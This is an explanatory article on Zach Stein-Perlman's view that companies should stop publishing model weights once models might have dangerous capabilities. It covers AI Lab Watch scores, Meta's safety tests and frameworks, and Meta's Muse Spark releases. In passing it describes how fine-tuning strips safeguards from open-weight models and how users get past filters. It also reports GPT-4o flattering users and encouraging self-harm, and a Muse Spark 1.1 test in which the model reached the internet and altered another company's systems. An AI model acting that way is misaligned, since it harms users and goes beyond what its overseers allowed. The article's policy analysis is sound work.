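# Zach Stein-Perlman on publishing the weights of frontier AI models

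## What Stein-Perlman says companies should do with model weights

Zach Stein-Perlman is a writer on AI strategy and governance who ran AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on their safety practices. Among other things, he looked at how companies let the public use their models. Some companies keep a model on their own computers and offer it through a controlled service. Others release an open-weight model, publishing its weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) so that anyone can download them and run the model independently. Stein-Perlman holds that once a company's models might have dangerous capabilities, the company should offer them through a service and not publish the weights. Dangerous capabilities are abilities that could seriously help someone cause mass harm, chiefly with biological or chemical weapons or through cyberattacks.

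Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024 and ran it alone, without funding or ties to any organisation. He wrote on its home page that he was motivated by worry about future powerful AIs "causing an existential catastrophe", which usually means human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He added a notice there that he had stopped maintaining the site as of September 2025 and might return to it or hand it to someone else. He has written only a few sentences about publishing weights, in posts and comments, the latest from August 2025. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, he has since described his work as researching donation opportunities, and his two later posts that year are about political donations and tax.

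### Weights and API access

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, often many billions, called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the program produces useful text, and the weights store what the model has learned. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long chain of multiplications and additions. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can do this calculation anywhere, without the training data or training code, and a developer can publish the weights while keeping the data and code secret.

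The usual alternative to publishing weights is access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the computers of the developer or a hosting company. The developer can check each request before running the model and each answer before sending it to the customer. It can also record what each customer requests, close the accounts of customers who break its rules, and replace the model when someone discovers a fault.

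A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of this. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain that the model then runs on machines the developer cannot see, so the developer has no central point for spotting suspicious requests or blocking the people who make them. Users can trivially switch off any filters that came with the download. They can also train the model further, and according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, safeguards against harmful behaviour are quick and cheap to remove from an open-weight model.

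The developer also cannot take the model back. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served from its own computers, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer can stop offering the download, which the UK AI Security Institute thinks can still slow a model's spread, but existing copies keep working.

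API access does not guarantee safety either. Users sometimes find prompts that get past a closed model's safeguards, and several of the tampering experiments that Casper and colleagues cite used developers' own services for customising models. But the developer can still notice misuse and respond. Casper and colleagues also regard freedom from central control as key to the benefits of open-weight models, including wider research.

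### The October 2024 rule

In AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do*, published on 21 October 2024, Stein-Perlman makes recommendations on topics from computer security to public statements. To address misuse, he first asks companies to run good evals, tests that measure what a model can do, before they release a model. Once models might have dangerous capabilities, he says companies should deploy them so that users cannot reach those capabilities. To do this, he first recommends that they "deploy via API or similar rather than releasing weights". He then recommends monitoring requests to block suspicious messages and identify suspicious users, and "maybe" training the model to refuse harmful requests and resist attempts to trick it. If a plan would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, he says the company should deploy more narrowly or more cautiously.

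Because Stein-Perlman uses the phrase "might have", his recommendation applies whenever a company cannot rule out that its model could help someone build a weapon. How confidently the company can rule this out depends on its tests, so he asks for realistic threat models and good elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability, for example by giving it tools and room to reason. He also wants companies to publish the results and give outside evaluators good access. Poor testing could make a dangerous model look harmless and lead the company to publish weights it cannot recall. He gives no score or threshold for "might have", and he warns in the introduction that some of the recommendations are not fully specified.

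Ten months later, four companies had reached the trigger by their own account. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their most powerful models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, might have dangerous biology capabilities. They meant that the models could substantially help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons. Until about May 2025 the companies had said their models lacked such capabilities, and Stein-Perlman had argued that their published test results did not support the claim. His complaint suggests that he would read "might have" strictly and would not clear a model on its developer's word alone.

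He opens the 2025 post by saying that a developer can show an AI system is safe either by showing that it lacks dangerous capabilities or by showing that it is safe despite having them. The second way relies on safeguards. In a footnote he explains that the developer controls these when people use the model through an API, but people who have the weights "can easily disable safeguards". He does not draw the consequence for open release, but it follows fairly directly that a company that wants to publish weights has to rely almost entirely on showing that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. Once it can no longer say that with confidence, it has few other ways to show that the model is safe.

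"Or similar" allows other arrangements in which the developer keeps control, though Stein-Perlman does not list them. His post of 20 April 2024, *Staged release*, gives some idea of the range. The term goes back to GPT-2, an early language model whose weights OpenAI published in four steps during 2019, from a version with 124 million parameters (another word for weights) in February to the full 1.5 billion in November. The company used the intervals to look for problems. By 2024, Stein-Perlman noted, people mostly used the term for models available only through an API, where it could mean releasing a weaker version first, admitting few users, or switching off certain functions. For closed frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time, he tentatively asked companies to withhold fine-tuning and powerful add-on software at first. Fine-tuning is further training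 that changes how an existing model behaves. A commenter, David, extended the argument to open-weight releases, saying that staged release implies not publishing weights immediately.

The AI Lab Watch post is about "responsible labs" acting alone. Stein-Perlman thinks the recommendations are important enough, and the burden small enough, that a responsible frontier company should follow them even if its competitors do not, giving up some competitiveness for safety. He adds that companies acting together could accept greater burdens. He instead asks companies he does not consider responsible, which might be the most inclined to ignore the rule on weights, mainly to be transparent and to become responsible. In a comment from early 2025, he said he wanted such companies to write a great responsible scaling policy, a published document (also called a safety framework) that ties precautions to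 a model's capabilities.

Stein-Perlman's condition leaves a company free to publish the weights of a model that it has good reason to think harmless, and he does not say that open-weight models are bad in general. He does not propose a law either. In the post's short passage on policy, he asks companies to inform policymakers about AI capabilities and not to obstruct good policy, but he does not mention weights. He applied the same condition in February 2025, when he noted with some approval that Meta's new safety framework suggested the company would withhold the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities.

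### His doubts about misuse

Stein-Perlman is less sure of this advice than of most of his list. He calls the AI Lab Watch post incomplete, says he mostly does not justify its recommendations, and acknowledges that they may not stay correct. He thinks they are generally cost-effective, but in a footnote he names two exceptions about which he feels "unconfident". One is misuse prevention as a whole, which includes the sentence about weights. His reason is that "misuse has positive second-order effects", but he does not say what they are. Perhaps he means that limited harm, seen early, would lead companies and governments to take the larger dangers seriously.

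He also had a reservation about timing. In *Staged release*, six months before the rule, he wrote that AI had not yet reached the warning signs for dangerous capabilities. He thought new models rarely advanced the frontier by much, and he saw little need to smooth out such small steps. He expected this to change when AI entered a "danger zone" in which fairly small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. In the October rule, he likewise says what companies should do once a condition holds, without claiming that it already does.

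In spring 2025, after the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was cutting the time it spent on safety testing, Stein-Perlman criticised the company for breaking its commitments. He also offered two guesses: that "maybe short-term misuse isn't so scary", and that maybe the short-term risk comes mostly from open-weight or stolen models, because a developer can withdraw or fix the others if misuse appears. If the first guess is right, the whole subject is less urgent. In the same comment he suggested that, instead of finishing every test before launch, a company could run the slow tests afterwards, keep a safety margin, and make its filters more sensitive in the first weeks, when it knows least about the risk. A company that publishes weights on the first day could not do this, because it would have no filters left to adjust.

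By August 2025 Stein-Perlman was calling misuse through APIs "relatively unimportant" compared with the theft of weights and misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. This judgment does not carry over to open-weight models, because two of his several reasons depend on how a company releases its model. One is that the company only has to avoid giving help beyond what people can already get from open-weight models, stolen models and models with weak safeguards. On that reasoning, each more capable open-weight release leaves closed companies with less to prevent, even though the total danger may well have grown. The other is that people will notice misuse before it becomes catastrophic, and in the worst case "companies can just stop widely deploying models", an option available only to a company that still controls the weights.

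### Published and stolen weights

His strongest argument about the spread of weights concerns theft. The security part of the AI Lab Watch post discusses AI that can massively accelerate AI research, which he thought could plausibly appear as early as 2027. If the weights of such a model spread, he argues, others could use it to build its successors and would quickly have still more powerful AI. Misuse and conflict between states would become possible. Countries could no longer coordinate in ways that depend on only a few actors having the technology, and American companies could not slow down on their own without losing their lead.

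He makes this argument about stolen weights and does not repeat it in the passage on misuse. Applying it to weights that a company publishes on purpose is an inference, but much of it carries over because the consequences depend on who ends up with the weights and hardly at all on how they got them. His 2025 post supports this inference. In it, he recommends the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND for the models of the day, because criminals might steal the weights, which could lead to them "being published or otherwise proliferating widely". He thus treats publication as one way a theft can cause harm. He judged that the spread of those models to extremists would raise biological risk "somewhat", and that future models would be much more dangerous.

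A thief may keep stolen weights secret, whereas publication gives them at once to rivals, criminals and safety researchers, which spreads both the danger and the benefits more widely. The misuse rule also has a different threshold from the argument about proliferation. The rule applies when a model might seriously help with, say, a biological weapon, while the argument applies to AI that speeds up AI research on a large scale, a point a model could reach later or by another route. For that second kind of AI, Stein-Perlman was prepared to consider security that costs $10 billion to set up and another $10 billion a year, and that slows research by 75 per cent. A company willing to accept anything like that to protect its weights from thieves would have little reason to publish them.

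## How AI Lab Watch scored companies that publish weights

### The 2024 criterion

Stein-Perlman had taken a position on open weights six months before his October rule, in the first version of his scorecard. Stein-Perlman (2024) explained in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* that he had collected actions companies could take to make AI safer and judged several companies against them. One group of criteria covered deployment, or how a company makes a finished model available. A company could meet the first of these criteria by keeping its most powerful models private or by releasing them "via API or similar". A company that published weights could also meet the criterion if it had "some specific risk-assessment-result that would make it stop".

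That last option was fairly generous, because a company could publish the weights of every model it made and still qualify by saying, for example, that it would stop once tests showed a model giving a novice substantial help with a pathogen. The criterion set no minimum for how alarming the result had to be, so a company could in principle have picked a result that no test was likely to produce.

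The remaining deployment criteria required particular safeguards, such as verifying who customers are ("know your customer", or KYC, checks) and enforcing the company's rules against people who break them. Companies cannot consistently impose these safeguards on people who have downloaded the weights, so a developer of open-weight models could meet the first criterion and still lose points on the others.

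### The dispute at the launch

Stein-Perlman wanted criticism when he launched the site. He had originally wanted it to attract attention, but he told a commenter that he had realised weeks earlier that it wouldn't. He launched it largely to find out whether the project was worth continuing and what it should aim for.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, replied with a long list of objections. He had expected the "deployment" heading to cover things like output filters, but it seemed to penalise open release. He thought this odd, because open release was "not clearly bad right now", and said the label should be clearer if this was the main purpose. He also disputed the site's statement that Meta released all of its weights. He pointed out that Meta had held back many image and video models because of deepfakes, so it was weighing harms and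 benefits to some extent. He quoted Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, saying that the company would decide whether to open a model after looking at what it and others observed and what it could mitigate.

A second commenter, who had given Stein-Perlman feedback before the launch, at first thought Hendrycks was wrong about the penalty, but agreed with him after looking more closely and called it a bug. In the commenter's view, the opening criterion allowed a company with a good risk assessment to publish weights without penalty, but the specific safeguards listed after it did not. Some of those safeguards were impossible to impose consistently on open weights. They were also not worth imposing on the models of the day, which posed little risk, yet the site seemed to score companies on whether they already had them in place. The commenter wanted the site to give credit to a company with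 a credible plan to introduce the safeguards once its models were powerful. A company with an excellent policy for assessing risk could then publish weights without losing points whenever the benefits seemed to outweigh the downsides.

The commenter's example was Llama 3 70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model that Meta had published less than two weeks before the site went up. The commenter thought releasing it would be good if the release was part of a good overall policy, set no bad precedent and revealed no secrets about the model's design. Given these conditions, the commenter may not have approved of Meta's actual release. But the comment shows that someone who shared many of Stein-Perlman's worries could think that publishing the weights of a strong 2024 model was probably good.

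Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed. He suggested that a company should get the point for customer checks if it either carried them out or showed that it was ready to and had named the level of capability or risk at which it would start. He added that this threshold must not be too high. Otherwise, a company could qualify with a promise it would never have to keep. In a footnote, he admitted that parts of his site contradicted the principle he had just accepted, including a statement that the criteria "require keeping weights private".

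He had not put much effort into this point because he did not believe that correcting it would change any company's score. If he was right, Meta lacked a credible plan as well as the safeguards, and would have scored no better under criteria that treated open release fairly. His critics had shown that he wrote the test badly, without showing that Meta deserved a higher score.

If a company gets credit for plans, it can collect points by making promises. The next person to reply in the thread raised this problem and argued that promises should certainly not count for security, where a company should have to show that its weights are safe from theft. Hendrycks had made a similar complaint in his list, saying that the site gave too many points for voluntary commitments, which companies can easily break. His two objections are in tension. If a company publishes the weights of harmless models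 today, its plan for a dangerous model is almost the only evidence of how it would behave, and outsiders cannot check the plan until such a model exists.

Stein-Perlman also considered giving a company full points for a risky release if it said it was releasing the model to inform, scare or wake people up, and that this benefit outweighed the direct risk of existential catastrophe and the other downsides. He found it "conceivable" that a perfectly responsible company would do this. The idea may help explain his later remark about the positive second-order effects of misuse. He left this exception out of the scorecard, and noted that covering every nuance would make the criteria harder to read.

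### The 2025 scores

By the following summer Stein-Perlman had reorganised the AI Lab Watch scorecard. The version of 13 July 2025 covers seven companies in seven categories. He gave each company a percentage in each category and weighted the categories to get an overall score.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
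| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
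| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Overall score** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

Scheming, in the second row, is when an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining their safety measures to gain power.

Misuse prevention is the category closest to the old deployment criteria, but its description differs from them in two ways. First, companies should "prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse", and their safeguards need to work only once models can enable catastrophic harm, which is much closer to what the second commenter had asked for. Second, the description mentions only "deployments via API", not publishing weights. A company that publishes all its weights could still earn points by preparing API safeguards for a future dangerous model, but one that planned to keep publishing regardless of the danger would have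 nothing to prepare.

Meta and DeepSeek, the two companies in the table best known for open-weight models, both scored zero for misuse prevention. These scores aren't necessarily a penalty for open release, since xAI and Microsoft also scored zero, and xAI was keeping the weights of its newest models private. Anthropic, the highest scorer, got only 12 per cent.

The arithmetic also shows how little this category has to do with Meta's low overall score. Meta scored above zero in only three categories, so its total is

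0.27 × 1 + 0.21 × 2 + 0.14 × 28 ≈ 4.6,

which rounds to 5 per cent. Full marks for misuse prevention would have added 12 points, for a total of about 16.6, still slightly below OpenAI's 17.4 before rounding. But no company came anywhere near full marks. If Meta had matched Anthropic's 12 per cent, it would have gained about 1.4 points and finished on 6 per cent.

Meta trailed Anthropic by about 23 points overall. Risk assessment, which covers testing models for dangerous capabilities, accounts for nearly 12 of those points, and safety research for between 5 and 6, so Meta's decision to publish weights does not by itself explain its low score. Stein-Perlman judged that Meta had also done very little to find out whether its models were dangerous, and his rule on weights depends on a company knowing whether they are.

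Release policy could also affect scores in other categories. In the security category, Stein-Perlman asks companies to prepare to protect weights and code, even from the most capable state hackers, by the time AI massively speeds up research. A company that planned to publish the weights of a model that capable could hardly score well. But in July 2025 DeepMind had the best score, at 5 per cent, and five of the seven companies had zero, so this category barely separated open developers from closed ones. Early that year, Stein-Perlman had written of security at AI companies that "nobody is prepared" and that nobody was trying to prepare.

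Publishing weights may even have raised companies' scores for safety research, the category in which it is most likely to help. Stein-Perlman asks companies to publish safety research and to give outside researchers deep access to their models. Anyone who downloads the weights can examine and alter a model in ways that an ordinary API does not allow, which may account for part of Meta's 28 per cent score in the category. Meta earned 3.9 of its 4.6 total points there, and DeepSeek earned most of its much smaller total there too.

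The low weight for misuse prevention is consistent with Stein-Perlman's other writing that year. In early 2025 he told a reader that the most important things for a relatively responsible company were security and control, with control meaning precautions that work even if an AI is acting against its developers. In August he called misuse through APIs relatively unimportant. Hendrycks had objected to this emphasis in 2024, saying the site was "highly fixated on rogue AIs" and gave biological risk too little attention. Someone who shared that view would count misuse more heavily, and the choice to publish weights could then affect a company's score more.

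Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers" and that the scoring weights and many of the scores were largely judgment calls. He set the weights partly by importance and partly by how informative the criteria could be, so the 12 per cent for misuse is not simply his estimate of how much misuse matters. He also had to work from public information, which shows whether a company has published its model weights but makes it very hard to judge how well a company guards the weights it keeps. When Hendrycks said that Google protected its assets better than OpenAI and Anthropic did, Stein-Perlman said he had the same impression but could not find objective criteria to capture it.

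The ranking also shows only how companies compare with each other. One reader warned at the launch that the top-ranked company could still pose a risk that reasonable people would find unacceptable. The leader scored 27 per cent, so a company could have overtaken Meta and still have met few of Stein-Perlman's recommendations.

In the last version of the scores, Stein-Perlman raised Meta from 1 per cent to 6 for risk assessment and lowered it from 28 to 25 for safety research. For misuse prevention, he raised Anthropic to 14 per cent, OpenAI to 9 and xAI to 1, but left Meta and DeepSeek at zero. In February he had read Meta's safety framework as suggesting that the company would withhold the weights of a dangerous model, but he gave Meta no credit for it in this category. In 2024 he had been willing to give credit for a credible plan with a threshold. Either he did not find Meta's plan credible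 enough, or he was now looking only for work on API safeguards.

### DeepSeek

Stein-Perlman gave his lowest overall score to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its main models. On the day one of them, DeepSeek-V3, came out in December 2024, he wrote in a short note that the company had published the weights and a paper, and that the model was powerful and cheap to run. He called it "mixture-of-experts-y". A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each piece of text, so even a very large one can run at fairly low cost.

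The low cost of training impressed him most. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and cost $5.6 million, or $2 per GPU-hour. Stein-Perlman called this "super cheap" and put two exclamation marks after the figure. He did not object to DeepSeek publishing the weights or discuss what people might do with them.

He was passing on news rather than judging the company, so the note doesn't show much approval. It is consistent with the conditional rule he had published two months earlier. His interest in the cost may matter more for the wider argument. If a company can train a powerful model for a few million dollars, more companies can afford to make one and publish it, and a responsible company that withholds its own weights will do less to limit what the public can download. Stein-Perlman did not make this point himself.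 Early in 2025 he shared an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about DeepSeek and export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China.

Stein-Perlman criticizes DeepSeek more directly in the scorecard, where he gave the company zero for risk assessment. In that category he asks for tests of dangerous capabilities and for uplift experiments, which compare how well people do a harmful task with and without a model's help. Without such tests, DeepSeek might not notice if it passed the point at which Stein-Perlman's rule applies.

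## His criticism of Meta's safety tests and release policy

Stein-Perlman's main complaint about Meta is that it published model weights without good evidence that this was safe. He has not argued that any particular Llama model was dangerous. A company can test a harmless model badly and do no damage by releasing it, but the same testing becomes a problem if the company uses it on a later, more capable model.

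### Llama and CyberSecEval

In a short 2025 post about one of Meta's newer models, Stein-Perlman summed up the company's record. He called the dangerous-capability evals in the Llama 3 paper "perfunctory" and objected that Llama 4's "so-called model card", the summary document that developers publish with a model, left out the eval results. Meta did not even state what the results indicated about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so readers could not tell whether it had found nothing or something it considered tolerable.

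He was harsher about CyberSecEval, a series of tests that Meta built to measure language models' hacking abilities and the risks they pose. Models scored low on the second version, CyberSecEval 2. Meta concluded that language models had "a ways to go" on the benchmark and were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence in their present state.

Other researchers then reran the tests with two basic aids. They let the model reason step by step before answering (known as chain of thought) and gave it tools. The score on one test rose from 5 per cent to 100 per cent. A person looking for a flaw in a program normally thinks the problem through, tries something, looks at the result and tries again. A model that has to answer without any of this may fail at a task it could otherwise do.

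Meta treated the low scores as a sign of what the models could do, but they partly reflected how Meta had tested them, so Stein-Perlman called its inference invalid. The higher score in the second experiment does not show that the models were dangerous, since someone attacking a real company also has to deal with large, unfamiliar systems and with defenders who may notice. But it means the low scores no longer support Meta's conclusion. The difference between the scores matters especially for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can add tools and ask it to reason.

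Meta's later paper CyberSecEval 3 listed the lack of chain of thought and tools as a "limitation" but kept the same method. Stein-Perlman thought the new results were still uninformative about the models' true capabilities. By admitting the limitation, Meta warned readers not to rely too heavily on the scores, but it had still not measured what the models could do with such ordinary help.

### The 2025 framework

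Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025, shortly before an AI summit in Paris. Many companies had promised to have such a policy by then, and about half of them had one. Stein-Perlman surveyed the policies and found them "mostly toothless". He said a "maximally lazy" framework would have vague or extremely high thresholds, poor or unspecified tests, a promise to make the model safe somehow, and nobody to hold the company to it. He thought the new frameworks, including Meta's, were basically like that.

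In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) listed six catastrophic outcomes, three involving cyberattacks and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each it described threat scenarios, such as a small group with little skill learning to carry out complex laboratory work. It sorted models into three levels of risk. A moderate-risk model gives no significant uplift, or extra help, towards a scenario, and Meta may release it. A high-risk model gives significant uplift but not enough to make the scenario possible. Meta would restrict such a model to a core research team and not release it unless safeguards brought the risk down to moderate. A model is critical-risk if the scenario would not happen without it and Meta cannot prevent the scenario in the planned deployment. Meta would stop developing such a model.

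Stein-Perlman did like the suggestion that Meta would withhold the weights of a dangerous model and, if it offered the model through an API, make the safeguards reasonably hard to trick. There were loopholes, he wrote, but Meta "hadn't articulated that principle before". Meta does not state the principle outright in its framework, where it also says it intends to keep releasing models openly. But it promises to judge a model's risk according to how it plans to release the model, including how people might enhance it. Since people can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, a high-risk model should rarely qualify for open release. If Meta applied the framework this way, it would follow a rule close to Stein-Perlman's own.

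He doubted that the thresholds would take effect in time. The cyber outcomes seemed to him to set a "very high" bar. One scenario involves automatically finding and exploiting flaws that teams of human experts would need a month or more, on average, to find. A model could help criminals a good deal without reaching that point. He also thought Meta could easily avoid ever triggering its promise to stop development. It could plan a narrower deployment, or point out that very aggressive safeguards would make the model safe, even if they made it much less useful.

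The thresholds were also vague. Meta gave no figure for significant uplift, saying the science of evaluation was not robust enough, and left the final assessment to senior decision-makers. Its point about the science is fair, and Stein-Perlman himself called it "genuinely hard" to turn thresholds into test results. But that difficulty makes accountability more important, and he found none in the framework. He wanted companies to publish their results and an outside auditor to review their tests and comment publicly.

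His remaining objection was that Meta could deploy a dangerous model if an existing one was similarly dangerous in the same ways. Meta measured uplift by comparing people who had the new model with people who had only existing resources, which included existing AI models. Suppose novices complete a dangerous step 10 per cent of the time with textbooks and the internet, 25 per cent with an existing model, and 30 per cent with Meta's new one. The new model adds 20 percentage points compared with having no AI, but only 5 compared with the existing model. The smaller figure is a reasonable measure of what one release adds, but each release also raises the baseline for the next, so many small increases could add up to a large one.

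### Code World Model

Stein-Perlman's 2025 post was mainly about Code World Model, a programming model whose weights Meta published along with a report on its risks. He called the report Meta's best eval report yet but still ranked the company's work below its competitors'.

Meta tested the model, found that it was weaker than other open-weight models, and inferred that publishing the weights was safe. Stein-Perlman rated the tests "meh" but thought that this might be acceptable, because Meta was comparing models, not trying to show that this one lacked dangerous capabilities. A test that underestimates two models by the same amount still shows which one is weaker, but the comparison could mislead if one model gains much more than the other from tools or further training.

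A reader asked why he thought the approach was new. He replied that it wasn't very new, and that he recalled Meta suggesting it in its safety framework. In earlier reports, though, Meta had mostly argued that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. He guessed this was partly because those models had been closer to the state of the art, so Meta would have had fewer stronger models to point to.

Stein-Perlman objected most to Meta's decision not to test malicious fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a model to remove its safeguards or improve its harmful abilities. Meta left it out because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Stein-Perlman called this "totally wrong". An expert can retrain the model and publish the new weights, which a novice can then download and misuse.

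Developers can test for this. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes how the company tried to make its open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges in a coding environment. Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level for biological risk. A result like this gives a developer much better grounds for publishing weights than a test of the unaltered model.

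Stein-Perlman was less sure that the omission had changed Meta's conclusion. He thought models generally didn't refuse the tasks in Meta's tests, some of which were deliberately harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so removing the safeguards might not have raised the scores. He did not know how much it mattered that someone could train new harmful abilities into the model. He wrote that this was perhaps fine because people could do the same to existing open-weight models.

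His October 2024 rule makes no exception for a model that is no worse than what people can already download, so his willingness to consider one here is a large concession. But he did not revise the rule, and a "perhaps" about one fairly weak model is little evidence that he would accept the exception in general.

He thought the omission mostly showed that Meta was "very confused about safety". He reminded readers that evals "don't really matter", except as a little evidence of a company's competence, since all the companies say that evals are part of their safety plans. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that depends on companies finding out what their models can do. He may have meant that the tests companies actually ran had little effect on the largest risks. By then he was also calling Meta's safety framework more or less meaningless, a harsher judgment than he had given in February.

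### The 2026 framework

Meta replaced the framework on 7 April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which keeps the three levels but changes what they mean and adds loss of control over AI as a third area of risk.

| Level | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift: release | Could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario: deploy |
| High | Significant uplift: do not release | Could substantially contribute if deployed: deploy only once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
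| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and safeguards cannot prevent it: stop development | Could substantially contribute during development, or would uniquely enable a scenario that safeguards cannot prevent: continue only if safeguards make the risk acceptable |

Meta no longer says "do not release" or "stop" at any level. This looks like a retreat, though the practical difference may be smaller, because the 2025 framework also let Meta release a high-risk model after safeguards had reduced the risk. Meta also replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" as its main standard, so a model can now reach the upper levels without being indispensable to a plot.

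In its new framework, Meta promises to fix several of the problems Stein-Perlman complained about. It says that before publishing weights it will train the model in the relevant dangerous fields to estimate the upper limit of its abilities, a kind of test it left out for Code World Model, and will consider attackers who can retrain the model. It also promises to give models suitable tools and generous computing budgets, and to look through the records for failures that a tester could easily fix, which should prevent a repeat of the problems with CyberSecEval 2.

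Meta now gives numbers for some thresholds. A model is rated moderate or lower for the main hacking scenarios if, given ten attempts at each task, it solves fewer than 75 per cent of the simple hacking challenges in every category. A model that does better must undergo more realistic tests. Meta also names two executives who are responsible for decisions, promises a risk report for each frontier release, and protects employees who report violations. But it leaves oversight to an internal governance team and its board, while Stein-Perlman had asked for an outside auditor who would comment publicly.

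Meta only partly changed the baseline. An outcome now falls within the framework if people could not bring it about without general-purpose AI, so Meta no longer excludes an attack just because an existing chatbot already makes it possible. But Meta's definition of an uplift study still lets the comparison group use existing AI models. The same model could look dangerous or fairly harmless depending on which baseline Meta uses.

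Meta's standard for safeguards raises a further problem for open weights. As an example of what it would accept for a high-risk model, Meta asks for safe responses to at least 80 per cent of the requests in a biological-weapons test, and to 40 per cent when testers use typical methods of tricking the model. A model could therefore pass even if an attacker succeeded more than half the time, though Meta says it may demand more in riskier cases. Meta could notice someone making repeated attempts on its own service, but not with downloaded weights. In 2025, Stein-Perlman had proposed a stricter standard, under which a skilled team should either fail to get dangerous help from the protected model or have to work so hard for it that causing harm is no easier than without AI.

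### Muse Spark

The day after publishing the framework, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, and kept the weights private. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* followed on 28 April. Before adding safeguards, Meta could not rule out that the model would contribute to the company's chemical and biological threat scenarios, and rated it high risk in that area. Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, set up systems to detect persistent misuse, and monitored users' behaviour over time. It then judged the remaining risk moderate or lower and released the model in its Meta AI assistant.

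Meta went further in July by offering Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers through an API. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta again rated the unprotected model high risk for chemical and biological weapons, and said it could no longer rule out the same level for cyberattacks. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the share solved on the first attempt had risen from 65.4 to 92.9 per cent. The safeguards had also improved. In one test, attempts to trick the model into breaking Meta's content rules succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time, down from 25.2 per cent for the first version.

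These two releases fit Stein-Perlman's rule well. Meta had models that might have dangerous capabilities, so it kept the weights private and relied on safeguards it controlled. But there is no good reason to credit him with the change. *Life After Llama* describes Muse Spark's closed release as part of a plan to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. In a policy paper on superintelligence, Zuckerberg had also signalled more caution about publishing Meta's most advanced models, The Decoder reported.

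Meta soon changed its policy again. In August, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), it announced a new focus on open-weight models. It released one called Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

MacCarthy (2026) objected in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a plan to publish weights was no reason to test version 1.2 less rigorously than version 1.1. During a cybersecurity test, version 1.1 had reached the internet because an outside company had set up the test wrongly, and the model had then altered another company's internal systems. MacCarthy wanted the US government to include open-weight models in its safety reviews, which went beyond anything Stein-Perlman had asked for in his advice to companies.

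Meta released the weights on 15 October 2026 under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is version 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them at a time, and it can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and that the model met the release thresholds of the company's latest framework, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

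This release is much harder to reconcile with Stein-Perlman's rule. Three months earlier Meta had rated the previous version high risk without safeguards, and a newer version is unlikely to be much less capable. Some safeguards that made version 1.1 acceptable depended on monitoring its use, which Meta cannot do with a downloaded copy. People can also undo the additional safety training, and the release came with software support for fine-tuning.

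Meta could still have a good case for publishing the weights if it retrained the model as an attacker would and found that it stayed below the high-risk level, or if it removed the dangerous knowledge in a way that is hard to reverse. It makes neither argument in the announcement. Under Stein-Perlman's rule, the company should not publish the weights without such evidence.

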